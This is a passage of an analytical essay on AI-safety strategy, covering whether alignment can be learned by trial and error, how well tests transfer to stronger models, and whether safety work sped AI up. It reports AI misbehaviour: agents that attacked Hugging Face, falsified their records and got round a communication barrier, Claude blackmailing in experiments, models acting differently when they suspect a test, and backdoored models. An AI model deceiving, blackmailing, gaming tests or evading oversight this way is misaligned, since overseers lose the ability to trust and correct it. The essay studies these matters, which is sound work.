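5. If the method fails badly enough at that point, nobody is left to correct it.
6. The project as a whole therefore gets one try, however many experiments come first.

Steps 2 and 5 are true almost by definition, so most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4. Yudkowsky supports these by analogy. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, even if they have become no cleverer in the meantime.

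He also responds to the argument that AI developers get many tries because they build many models, using the example of a new shoe company. The founders can redesign their shoe as often as they like, but they get only one try at the business, because they can't start again when the investors' money runs out.

### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA approved the Mars Observer mission in October 1984 and launched it in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. After 330 days of flight, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit around Mars, controllers permanently lost contact with it. Nobody could examine the wreck, so the cause is uncertain, but fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the flight, then exploded when the engine restarted.

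NASA had flown earlier probes and tested this one in conditions that resembled space. It knew the relevant physics as exactly as the mission required, and its staff had spent years thinking about what might go wrong. But no chamber on Earth could reproduce the eleven months of weightlessness during which the vapours built up, and NASA missed that effect. Yudkowsky thinks the mission would have failed much earlier without all this preparation. He expects AI researchers to miss more effects, because they understand the inside of a language model far less well than NASA understood a valve.

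The example is a better illustration of the limits of testing than of irretrievable failure, because NASA got another try. In 1996 it launched Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments and studied the planet for years.

The Maginot Line is a closer match for step 5. France began building these border forts in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. Its commanders estimated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, enough time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France fell. Some readers of the essay objected that the forts did their job of pushing any attack north into the Low Countries. If so, a different part of the French plan failed, but France could not go back and correct that part either.

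### Learning something and learning enough

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky said he was not claiming that any of the difficulties were impossible for human science to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. People often take him to mean that experiments on weak systems are useless, a reading he complains about at length.

One of Yudkowsky's examples comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which passes training signals very badly through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. The ReLU is far simpler and works much better, yet researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky thinks that alignment may have solutions this simple, and that developers will reach dangerous systems while their alignment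 methods are still the equivalent of sigmoids.

The field found the ReLU by trial and error, and taking decades was acceptable because a badly trained network harmed nobody. So the example counts against trial and error only if time is short or failures can't be undone. The question is therefore whether people will learn enough from weaker AI systems before they build stronger ones.

### Failures that trial and error does not catch

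Some reasons to doubt that these tests can replace reasoning in advance don't depend on a sudden jump in capability or a scheming AI. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see problems with AI and fix them as they arise. He concludes that anyone trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where people don't manage to do this.

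In one such case, training hides the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the reward is to stop the software from reporting errors, which makes the product worse. He thinks RLHF has the same defect. Training on people's ratings of a model's outputs removes some faults, but it also favours those the raters tend to overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't very intelligent and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

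The July 2026 incident fits this account quite well, since OpenAI's agents falsified their records but not their written reasoning. METR's investigators could therefore still read why many of the agents had joined the attack. This suggests a partial remedy, which is for developers to keep some evidence out of training, as OpenAI tries to do with written reasoning, so that problems remain visible there. They would have to resist the temptation to train on that evidence to make their models look better.

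Trial and error can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether they could be used to make a bomb, because testing it as a generator gives no reason to ask. Asking the AI for warnings helps only people who can judge the answer. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to choose between them. The obvious test is to make the powder himself, but he would be mixing explosives at home on the instructions of an adviser he does not trust.

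Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned the public. He says only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. But workers at an American plant that made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public-health experts were soon warning about exhaust fumes. Much of the delay in responding came from people discounting those warnings, as also happened at Chernobyl, and better tests would not have prevented that.

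Wentworth thinks trial and error fails more fundamentally when there is no measure of success. A campaigner can find out by experiment which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. People know roughly what they want in most engineering, but working that out is part of the alignment problem.

However, sorting cases into those where iteration works and those where it fails may be too crude. One reader replied that fields differ by degree in how quickly and reliably they get feedback, and that researchers can sometimes restate a problem to make part of it testable. The reader's example was getting a model to report what it knows, a problem that Christiano took up in 2021 and that researchers have since studied with small invented cases.

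*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 response to Wentworth, considers a borderline case of this kind, in which an AI accepts correction in situations that resemble its training. Careful developers would then try to proceed, one step at a time, to an AI that accepts correction everywhere. The writer was looking for a way to make this work but still thought that trying to build such a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

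### Learning from failures that are not fatal

Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that there will be a first critical try but expects researchers to learn a great deal before it. His main argument is that developers keep training as capability rises, so each system differs only a little from the one before. He argues that nobody plans to align a weak system and apply the result unchanged to a vastly stronger one.

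He also doubts that an AI could keep a dangerous ability hidden until it was ready to strike. Training rewards impressive work, so it selects against any system that holds back. Before an AI can design molecular machines, people should have seen an earlier one do something slightly less impressive. Researchers can study deception in advance, in models too weak to get away with it. Failing to solve deception would be catastrophic by itself, so the other hidden problems matter only if researchers solve it, and by then they can see those problems and work on them too.

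Yudkowsky answers arguments from gradual change with the example of Mars Observer, which travelled continuously to Mars and still failed at the end. Whether small steps help depends on which trait is changing. An accountant may get slightly better at hiding theft every year but suddenly decide to steal when the auditors stop visiting. Developers have a good chance of noticing if honesty declines slightly with each generation of models. But if models misbehave only when they could succeed, a long series of similar models could all behave well until one is capable enough.

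Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. Christiano therefore thinks people will have to be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning" for some of the highest-level questions, a concession to theory that people who cite him usually leave out. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder. Experiments may well reveal a serious fault, but a company could still fail to act on it.

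Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. A person who takes a sip would die if it contained a deadly poison, and could not learn from the mistake, but they have no reason to worry. People have also done very difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in settings that were similar enough to the real thing but had less at stake. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back.

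The claim that AI offers no such rehearsals needs a separate argument. Researchers might, for example, catch an AI trying to seize power long before any AI could succeed, and learn from that. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives several reasons why rehearsal is harder for AI than for spacecraft. People may be unable to judge whether a model's work is honest when the work is complicated. They cannot stage some of the situations they care about, such as a world in which someone has just cured cancer. Models may actively work against the tests. Fewer tests are also safe to run as models improve. For example, an extraordinarily persuasive system might be dangerous even to talk to.

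Researchers can put the same AI model through enormous numbers of situations, changing one detail at a time until they find which one produces the bad behaviour. Psychologists cannot do this with people, yet people trust one another with a good deal. Carlsmith thinks AI models may soon be tested far more thoroughly than people in the most sensitive jobs. He adds that if a model behaves well the first time it has a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm, developers gain some evidence about the next model and a capable assistant for studying it.

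### Between powerless and unstoppable

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and an "after", when it could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between them. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down and control like a tool, but which could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI to enter a similar middle stage, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and they think developers will find and correct problems during that stage.

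Supporters of this kind of testing can also point to OpenAI's models, which became much better at following users' instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, watched what went wrong and fixed the faults in the next version, without a theoretical breakthrough in alignment. Anyone who thinks this method will stop working has to explain why it has worked so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once they are all adults they will join together and burn their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That is a fair objection to using the story as evidence, but the reasoning behind it does not depend on dragons. A slow approach gives people more time to learn, but what they learn may no longer apply at the end. The Microsoft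 comparison has a weakness too. Microsoft is made up of people, many of whom would refuse to help it overthrow a government, so we can learn little from its restraint about how something of similar power with different motives would act.

Carlsmith makes the idea of a threshold more exact by asking which AIs would have to misbehave. He distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower humanity:

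| Who would have to seek power | Can people avoid ever being in this position? |
|---|---|
| One AI, acting alone | Perhaps, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Harder, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others |
| Many AIs without a common plan, within a short time | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them would not be enough |
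| Many AIs without a common plan, over a long time | Easier than within a short time, because people can deal with each case before the next |

If no single AI could take over, there would be no first critical try of the kind Yudkowsky usually describes, though there might still be one for a group of AIs acting together. Carlsmith suggested that developers could prevent coordination by denying AIs private channels of communication. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got round a barrier of this kind. None of them was a superintelligence, which weakens the case for this defence. But the incident was also the sort of survivable failure that Carlsmith hopes people will learn from.

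### Does one try mean likely failure?

Several readers objected that Yudkowsky's essay shows that a problem can be very hard despite many advantages, but not how hard AI safety is. Both sides in a war get one try, and usually one of them wins. Germany's advance through the Ardennes was a gamble that nobody could repeat, and it succeeded. An AI that tried to seize power might also get only one try, against people watching for it, though its failure would not necessarily prevent a later attempt by another AI.

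Yudkowsky's defenders say that this essay had a narrower purpose and that he has argued elsewhere, over about two decades, that alignment is difficult. The essay alone therefore can't justify his near-certainty of disaster. His confidence also depends on those other arguments, which Christiano finds too loose to support confident conclusions after several steps of inference.

One reader restated the problem as one of control, in which disaster follows when a project drifts off course faster than its operators can correct it. Viking 1's operators could no longer correct anything once the antenna moved. Mars Observer's operators could have acted, but no sensor showed them the vapour. France misjudged both how fast the Germans would advance and how fast it could respond. This restatement replaces a yes-or-no question with two speeds that people could try to estimate, though it doesn't settle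 how dangerous AI is either.

Developers would also have to succeed more than once, since a stronger system would follow the first dangerous one. If each of ten successive systems carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To stay safe indefinitely, developers would have to keep reducing the risk from each new system, which they could do only by learning from earlier ones.

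### When should theory lead?

Tom McGrath, who had recently left his job as a research scientist at DeepMind, argued in 2024 that AI safety needed more experiment and less theory. He also described when theory-led work would still be the right choice.

If AI abilities jumped sharply and all the important dangers lay beyond the jump, experiments on systems from before it would look like a waste of time. Even then, McGrath thought an experimenter should look for something similar in existing systems, for instance by studying abilities that appear suddenly as networks grow, and could investigate whether a very rapid takeoff is physically plausible. He also described an emergency in which dangerous systems are close and researchers know which problems matter, but nobody has any idea how to solve them. He considered the work on getting models to report what they know a good example of research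 suited to that case. He also valued theory as a source of completely new approaches.

The emergency case has several conditions, one of which is that specialists already know which problems matter most. That looks doubtful in 2026, since even Cotra misjudged what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. If specialists don't yet know, they need observations to find out, even when time is short.

The person who shared McGrath's essay on LessWrong offered the "grey goo" episode as a model of good practice. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, warned in 1986 that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world. After more research, he had concluded by 2004 that useful nanotechnology would not require machines that could spread out of control. That research was design work, since nobody had built the machines, so the episode supports careful theory at least as much as experiment.

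### What a thousand clean tests would show

Suppose developers test an AI system a thousand times and it never does anything dangerous. If the tests were independent and the chance of failure on each were p, the chance of a thousand clean results would be (1 − p)^1000, or about 5% when p is 0.3%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3%.

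With this limit on the failure rate, a system that people use a million times a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that use resembles testing. Suppose 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests. The tests then put no limit on the failure rate in that 1%, which could be as high as 100%. The limit for all use becomes 99% × 0.3% + 1% × 100%, or about 1.3%. Even a billion more tests of the same kind could not bring it below 1%. The developers would have to find out what the untested 1% consists of and test that.

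The hardest case is a system that behaves differently whenever it could succeed in doing serious harm. A safe test is by definition a situation in which it could not. Its failure rate when it has a real opportunity could therefore be anything from zero to 100%, regardless of the thousand test results. The overall average would hide this. If a real opportunity came once in a million uses and the system always took it, the average failure rate would be 0.0001%, far below the developers' limit.

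Tests could still help with this case if the system mistook a fake opportunity for a real one. Banks and police forces catch dishonest employees this way. The method works only as long as the employee does not suspect a trap, so its usefulness for AI depends a good deal on how well models recognise tests.

### Do models notice when someone is testing them?

In 2025 Joe Needham and four colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked several leading models to tell them apart. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50% and perfect recognition 100%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83%, against 92% for a group of humans. Both models and humans did better with records of AI agents carrying out tasks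 than with ordinary chat. This is worrying because agents can do more harm.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In its 2025 blackmail experiments, Anthropic investigated this by instructing Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. Claude blackmailed someone in 6.5% of the runs where it decided it was in a test and in 55.1% of those where it decided the situation was real. Someone who saw only the first group would have underestimated the rate in the second by a factor of more than eight. Anthropic did not control what Claude believed, though, so part of the difference could come from whatever led Claude to each belief.

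OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, came closer to showing cause and effect later that year. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to a task. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that suspecting a test made covert behaviour less common. An unknown share of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

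Developers now find in routine testing that models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. The true rate of suspicion is probably higher, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though Anthropic concluded that the model still generally behaved better than its predecessors. In February 2026 Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which voiced suspicion so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

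Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they knew that a scorer would judge their work. Rates of misbehaviour measured in tests can therefore be too low or too high, and a developer who wants to correct them has to know which is true for that model.

### How well do findings transfer?

The disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems remains true of stronger ones. If nearly all of it does, the first critical try will resemble the Moon landing, but if very little does, it will resemble the failed Mars Observer mission with much worse engineering. Some existing evidence supports each side.

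RLHF transferred well from weaker systems to stronger ones. Christiano and others tested it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and it later worked on far more capable language models. An Anthropic experiment from January 2024 was less encouraging. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this behavior with standard safety training. The behavior often persisted, most strongly in the largest models, so someone who had tested the safety training only on small models would have overestimated how well it worked. However, the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, so the result may not apply to faults that arise naturally.

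Researchers could measure more directly how well findings from weaker models transfer to stronger ones. Before a company trains its next model, its staff could use existing models to predict how often the new one will cheat, deceive or resist correction in specified situations. They would publish the predictions, test the new model and publish the errors. Comparing the predictions with the new model's behavior in real use would show how misleading the tests are. The most informative predictions would concern situations in which the model expects no consequences for misbehaving, because its behavior there is the hardest to infer from gradual trends.

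Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and test whether others can find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's internals or its training data. If researchers repeated the exercise with each new generation of models, they would learn whether their ability to find hidden faults was keeping up with the models' ability to conceal them.

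A record of this kind would still contain only failures that people had survived, so it could never include the failure Yudkowsky fears most. But it could show whether predictions became more or less accurate as capability increased. If they stayed accurate over several large increases, even when the models did not detect that they were being observed, Yudkowsky would need a specific reason to expect them to fail at the next one. If the errors grew with each increase, Barnett and Christiano would have to explain why the next one would be safe.

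## Did acting on these arguments make AI safer or speed AI up?

Since about 2010, people who feared advanced AI have founded and funded laboratories and invented ways to make models behave better. Whether this reduced the danger depends largely on how rivals, investors and customers respond once a model, or the method that trained it, is public. Testing a model can show how it behaves, but not how these groups will respond.

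People acting on these arguments usually aimed for differential progress, which in AI means advancing alignment faster than capabilities. In 2002, Bostrom had proposed the same approach for dangerous technologies in general. Ngo (*What just happened?*, 2026) thinks this aim had little influence on MIRI's research but became important as the field drew in many effective altruists, who try to judge actions by how much good they do.

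Even successful alignment research can do net harm if it speeds up AI. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and researchers complete two units of useful alignment work a year, so they will have 20 units when it arrives. A new project adds three units but brings the danger forward by one year. The total is then 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, a small gain. If the project brings the danger forward by two years, the total is 8 × 2 + 3 = 19, a net loss even though the research was sound. The loss is greater in a growing field, because the lost years are the last ones, when the most people would have been working.

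Nobody can measure alignment in units like these, and estimating how far a project brought the danger forward is at least as hard.

### Warnings that reached people who wanted to build

The first action was to tell people about superintelligence. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind, to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture fund became an early backer. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk recommended it to his followers, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, mostly for grants to safety researchers. By December he was co-chairman of OpenAI, a new AI laboratory.

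The same publicity therefore brought safety research some of its first substantial funding and helped create two of the companies now racing to build AGI. Judging the warnings only by these companies would be unfair, because people deserve to be told about a danger to their lives. But the early writers mostly expected people who understood the danger to become more cautious, and some of the most powerful people who understood it decided they should build AI themselves.

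### OpenAI and the grant that was meant to steer it

Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement, it said that the world would need a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and that it would encourage its researchers to publish.

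Critics objected immediately that publishing everything would also help careless developers. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, partly answered this within weeks when he privately told colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that, despite its worries about AI, it had to work at the cutting edge of capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first.

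In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million in total donations that OpenAI says it received. Open Philanthropy disagreed with some of what OpenAI had said about risk, especially OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, but it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. The grant page also disclosed Karnofsky's close personal ties to two OpenAI researchers.

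The money probably changed little in the long run, because Microsoft invested $1 billion only two years later, after OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm. The effect of the board seat is harder to assess. Karnofsky may have improved decisions before he left in 2021, but outsiders have no way to check. In November 2023 the board, which by then included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This showed that a majority of the board could not enforce its decision against the opposition of staff and investors. It did not directly test what Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of neglecting safety.

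### How RLHF works

Meanwhile, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the version that OpenAI later used for language models, it has three stages:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model gives several answers to each of many other requests, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer.
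3. The first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people will choose. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 1/(1 + e^-d). That chance is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead. In the third stage, developers also penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from the version that imitated people. Without that penalty, it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

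Training AI on human judgements appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. This addressed an old worry that AI designers would have to state their goals exactly and would get them wrong.

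Christiano, who helped lead the work, meant RLHF as a first step. He wanted to show that the simplest form of human feedback was practical, so that researchers could move on to its deeper faults and to remedies such as iterated amplification. Some of the work did examine those faults. In a 2020 project on summarising text, OpenAI's researchers trained models increasingly hard to maximise a reward model's scores. The scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less.

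A commenter under Ngo's essay noted that Yudkowsky had praised this line of work. Another explained that Yudkowsky was pleased mainly because the researchers had realised their method would break under too much pressure and measured when it did. Ngo called Yudkowsky's approval surprising and useful evidence, and said it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

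### A small model that people preferred

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a set of language models trained with RLHF to follow instructions. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. These contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

RLHF made the ability that a model already had much easier to use. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. The result does not mean that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems. The evaluator Beth Barnes has raised the suspicion that the result was inflated because OpenAI had trained the model on the tastes of the people judging it. OpenAI had partly checked for this by asking contractors who had provided no training data, and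 their preferences were similar. But OpenAI had hired them through the same suppliers, so the result may be weaker evidence of what the general public prefers.

Applying RLHF to the largest InstructGPT model took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better way to help customers than training larger ones. This was encouraging news about alignment, as they intended, but it also meant that a company could now make its product much more attractive by adding a safety technique that took relatively little computing.

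InstructGPT was a careful experiment with real models and real users' requests, and it clearly showed what the contractors preferred. But OpenAI could not learn from it what other companies would do after reading the paper, or how many more chips investors would buy.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from small differences in how it collected the data. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later. Microsoft soon agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more, and Google hurried to release a rival.

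ChatGPT also drew partly on WebGPT, an earlier project that let a model search the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers the project's leader, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A colleague from that time says he argued against the alignment justification.

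Christiano published a defence of the RLHF research in January 2023. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. As RLHF became more valuable, he argued, other people would have developed it anyway. He expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, since there were few of them and they were not trying to speed it up. But he warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment.

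Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF had done much to turn a language model into a product that ordinary people wanted to use, and that this product had set off a surge of investment and competition. Safety research that contributes to such a surge may have a large effect even if few people do it.

Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT paper against Christiano. He takes the larger model in the headline comparison to have already had supervised fine-tuning, which would make the result a direct answer to Christiano. But the paper describes that model simply as GPT-3. In the chart Ngo cites, the supervised model is the baseline against which contractors judged the others. The paper does report that supervised fine-tuning improved on GPT-3 and that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning, but it does not show that RLHF added as much as a hundredfold increase in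 size would.

Ngo's other evidence is Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened users and declared its love for them in February 2023. He says Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. If so, that supports his argument, but Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as being able to search the web.

For much of 2022, the best model OpenAI sold to developers was one it had trained on good examples, without reinforcement learning. That model followed instructions fairly well but caused far less excitement than ChatGPT. RLHF may explain the difference, but OpenAI had also changed the format to a conversation, improved the underlying model and put it on a free website that anyone could use. Because all these changes came at about the same time, we can't tell from the launch how much each one mattered. Christiano may have underestimated RLHF, but Habryka's case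 depends partly on crediting RLHF with some of the website's effect.

### Anthropic, and the need for something to study

The case for building larger models rested partly on safety. *What just happened?* quotes Amodei telling the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". At OpenAI he pushed for scaling up GPT-2 and then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this scaling internally. But Christiano did not criticise the company publicly while he worked there, and Ngo thinks this silence, combined with his reputation for careful thought, made OpenAI's whole strategy look safer.

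Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company said it would study large models to make them more reliable, interpretable and steerable. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to them. It said it generally did not publish work on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, releasing it only after others had released comparable systems.

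Anthropic held back a product that might have made it famous. Its models later became some of the most capable in the world. That is hard to reconcile with the wish in the 2023 statement, unless the company believes its competitors would have moved just as fast without it. Ngo credits Anthropic for the delay but thinks the company ignores how much Amodei's work at OpenAI helped create the race it says it must now win.

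Ngo also objects to how Anthropic described its research. Its first alignment paper, in December 2021, proposed a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", with the aim of making it helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that no assistant of this kind was widely used at the time, so Anthropic was building one in order to have something to align. A defender could reply that the work produced results, since the experiments on cheating and blackmail described earlier needed such models. Both points can be true, and Anthropic's researchers could hardly have studied an assistant without also learning how to build a better one.

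It is unclear even whether Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude helped or hurt. A commenter on the essay suggested that if Anthropic had released Claude before ChatGPT, it might have become the chatbot most people use, giving the company more influence over politicians and the public. Whether an earlier release would have been good depends on what Anthropic would have done with that influence and how much sooner the race would have started.

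### The overhang argument

Some researchers argued that faster progress could make AI safer by reducing an overhang, a stock of unused resources, such as chips, money or known techniques, that developers could suddenly apply to AI. If that stock grows while progress is slow, AI's abilities may make a larger and more dangerous jump when developers start to use it. The researchers argued that using it up early would make later progress more gradual.

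Christiano made this argument about both RLHF and spending. He argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. He would also much rather reach transformative AI when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. If companies can't afford more than $100 billion for one run and will raise spending tenfold a year once they see what is possible, this extremely fast growth could last two years starting from $1 billion but only one year starting from $10 billion.

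The drawback is that dangerous AI also arrives sooner. Suppose early spending brings it three years closer but stretches the final stage, from nearly dangerous systems to superintelligence, from one year to two. People would lose three early years and gain one late year, which is worthwhile only if the late year is worth more than the three early ones. Supporters think late years are worth much more, because researchers then have nearly dangerous systems to study and governments are paying attention.

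Altman also used the argument in February 2023, when he wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less spare computing power. Ngo says he took such claims at face value until he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Someone who wants to limit spare computing power has little reason to build more chip factories.

Ngo also objects more generally that the argument can justify speeding up almost anything. Someone who advances algorithms assumes that a shortage of money or chips will slow progress later, while someone who attracts investment assumes that some other shortage will. He gives examples of safety advocates who helped AI researchers get American visas or considered starting a large European AI project. If people speed up every input, no shortage is left to slow progress. He calls this a "bottleneck of the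 gaps". Progress also tends to build on itself, so work done early usually lets people do more later.

The supply of chips was the best remaining candidate for a limit, but Ngo thinks it now looks like a weak one. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many safety researchers also expect that AI may soon improve its own software very quickly on existing chips. If they are right, work to reduce the hardware overhang helped bring that moment closer.

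A commenter replied that nobody had denied that progress now would bring the critical period forward. The claim was that the period would last longer, because software that improves itself should still improve more slowly on fewer chips. This is a sound defence of the argument in theory. But another commenter observed that the period now seems likely to coincide with the fastest growth in chip supply. If so, the attempts to use up the overhang came at nearly the worst possible time.

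The argument therefore isn't absurd, but it depends on numbers that nobody had. To use it responsibly, a laboratory would have to know how many years it was giving up, how much longer the final stage would last, and whether its own success would cause others to build more chips. Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems that are hard to evaluate, defends much of the work that Ngo attacks, but he finds the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect.

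### The charge that the field achieved the opposite of its aim

Ngo believes these episodes form a pattern he calls pessimization, in which people who set out to advance alignment more than capabilities ended up advancing capabilities more. He thinks they wanted to do something important, and that the AI companies' money and prestige made some arguments more attractive than others. People can almost always imagine a future in which a favoured project does good. He includes himself, saying he once downvoted a post critical of OpenAI because he was afraid of alienating the company.

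He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. That would take "large-scale consequentialist reasoning which I can't do reliably", he writes. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power, so he prefers rules of conduct to forecasts of effects.

Several commenters thought that Ngo still needed the forecast. Researchers such as Christiano had claimed that the benefits of their work would outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, so a critic has to compare the two to show that they failed by their own standard. Ngo answered that he can judge their reasoning without judging the outcome, for instance by asking whether they stated what would have happened without their work and whether they changed their minds when ChatGPT appeared. Those checks could show that they reasoned badly, but not whether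 their work did more good than harm, because careful and careless reasoning can each lead to either result.

How well the field has done depends on what it is compared with. If nobody had worked on AI safety, alignment would probably be in a worse state at today's level of capability, so in that sense the field as a whole may have met its aim. A commenter sympathetic to Ngo proposed a stricter comparison, with a field whose members worked on alignment but refused to do capabilities research. By that comparison, it looks much more plausible that the actual field fell short. But such a field might not have attracted the same people or had the models it needed for its experiments.

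### Capabilities were easier to advance

A more charitable explanation is that researchers working on both capabilities and alignment made more progress on capabilities because it was the easier problem, not because they deceived themselves. A developer can measure whether a model writes better code, sell it if it does, and use the income to improve the next one. Alignment has no comparable measure, and some of its hardest problems may not appear until systems are more powerful.

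This is a good reason not to infer bad faith from the results. It is a weaker defence of the strategy, because people could have noticed the imbalance beforehand. If the same work advances both alignment and capabilities, and capabilities are easier to advance, then anyone planning to favour alignment has to explain what will keep the work from favouring capabilities instead.

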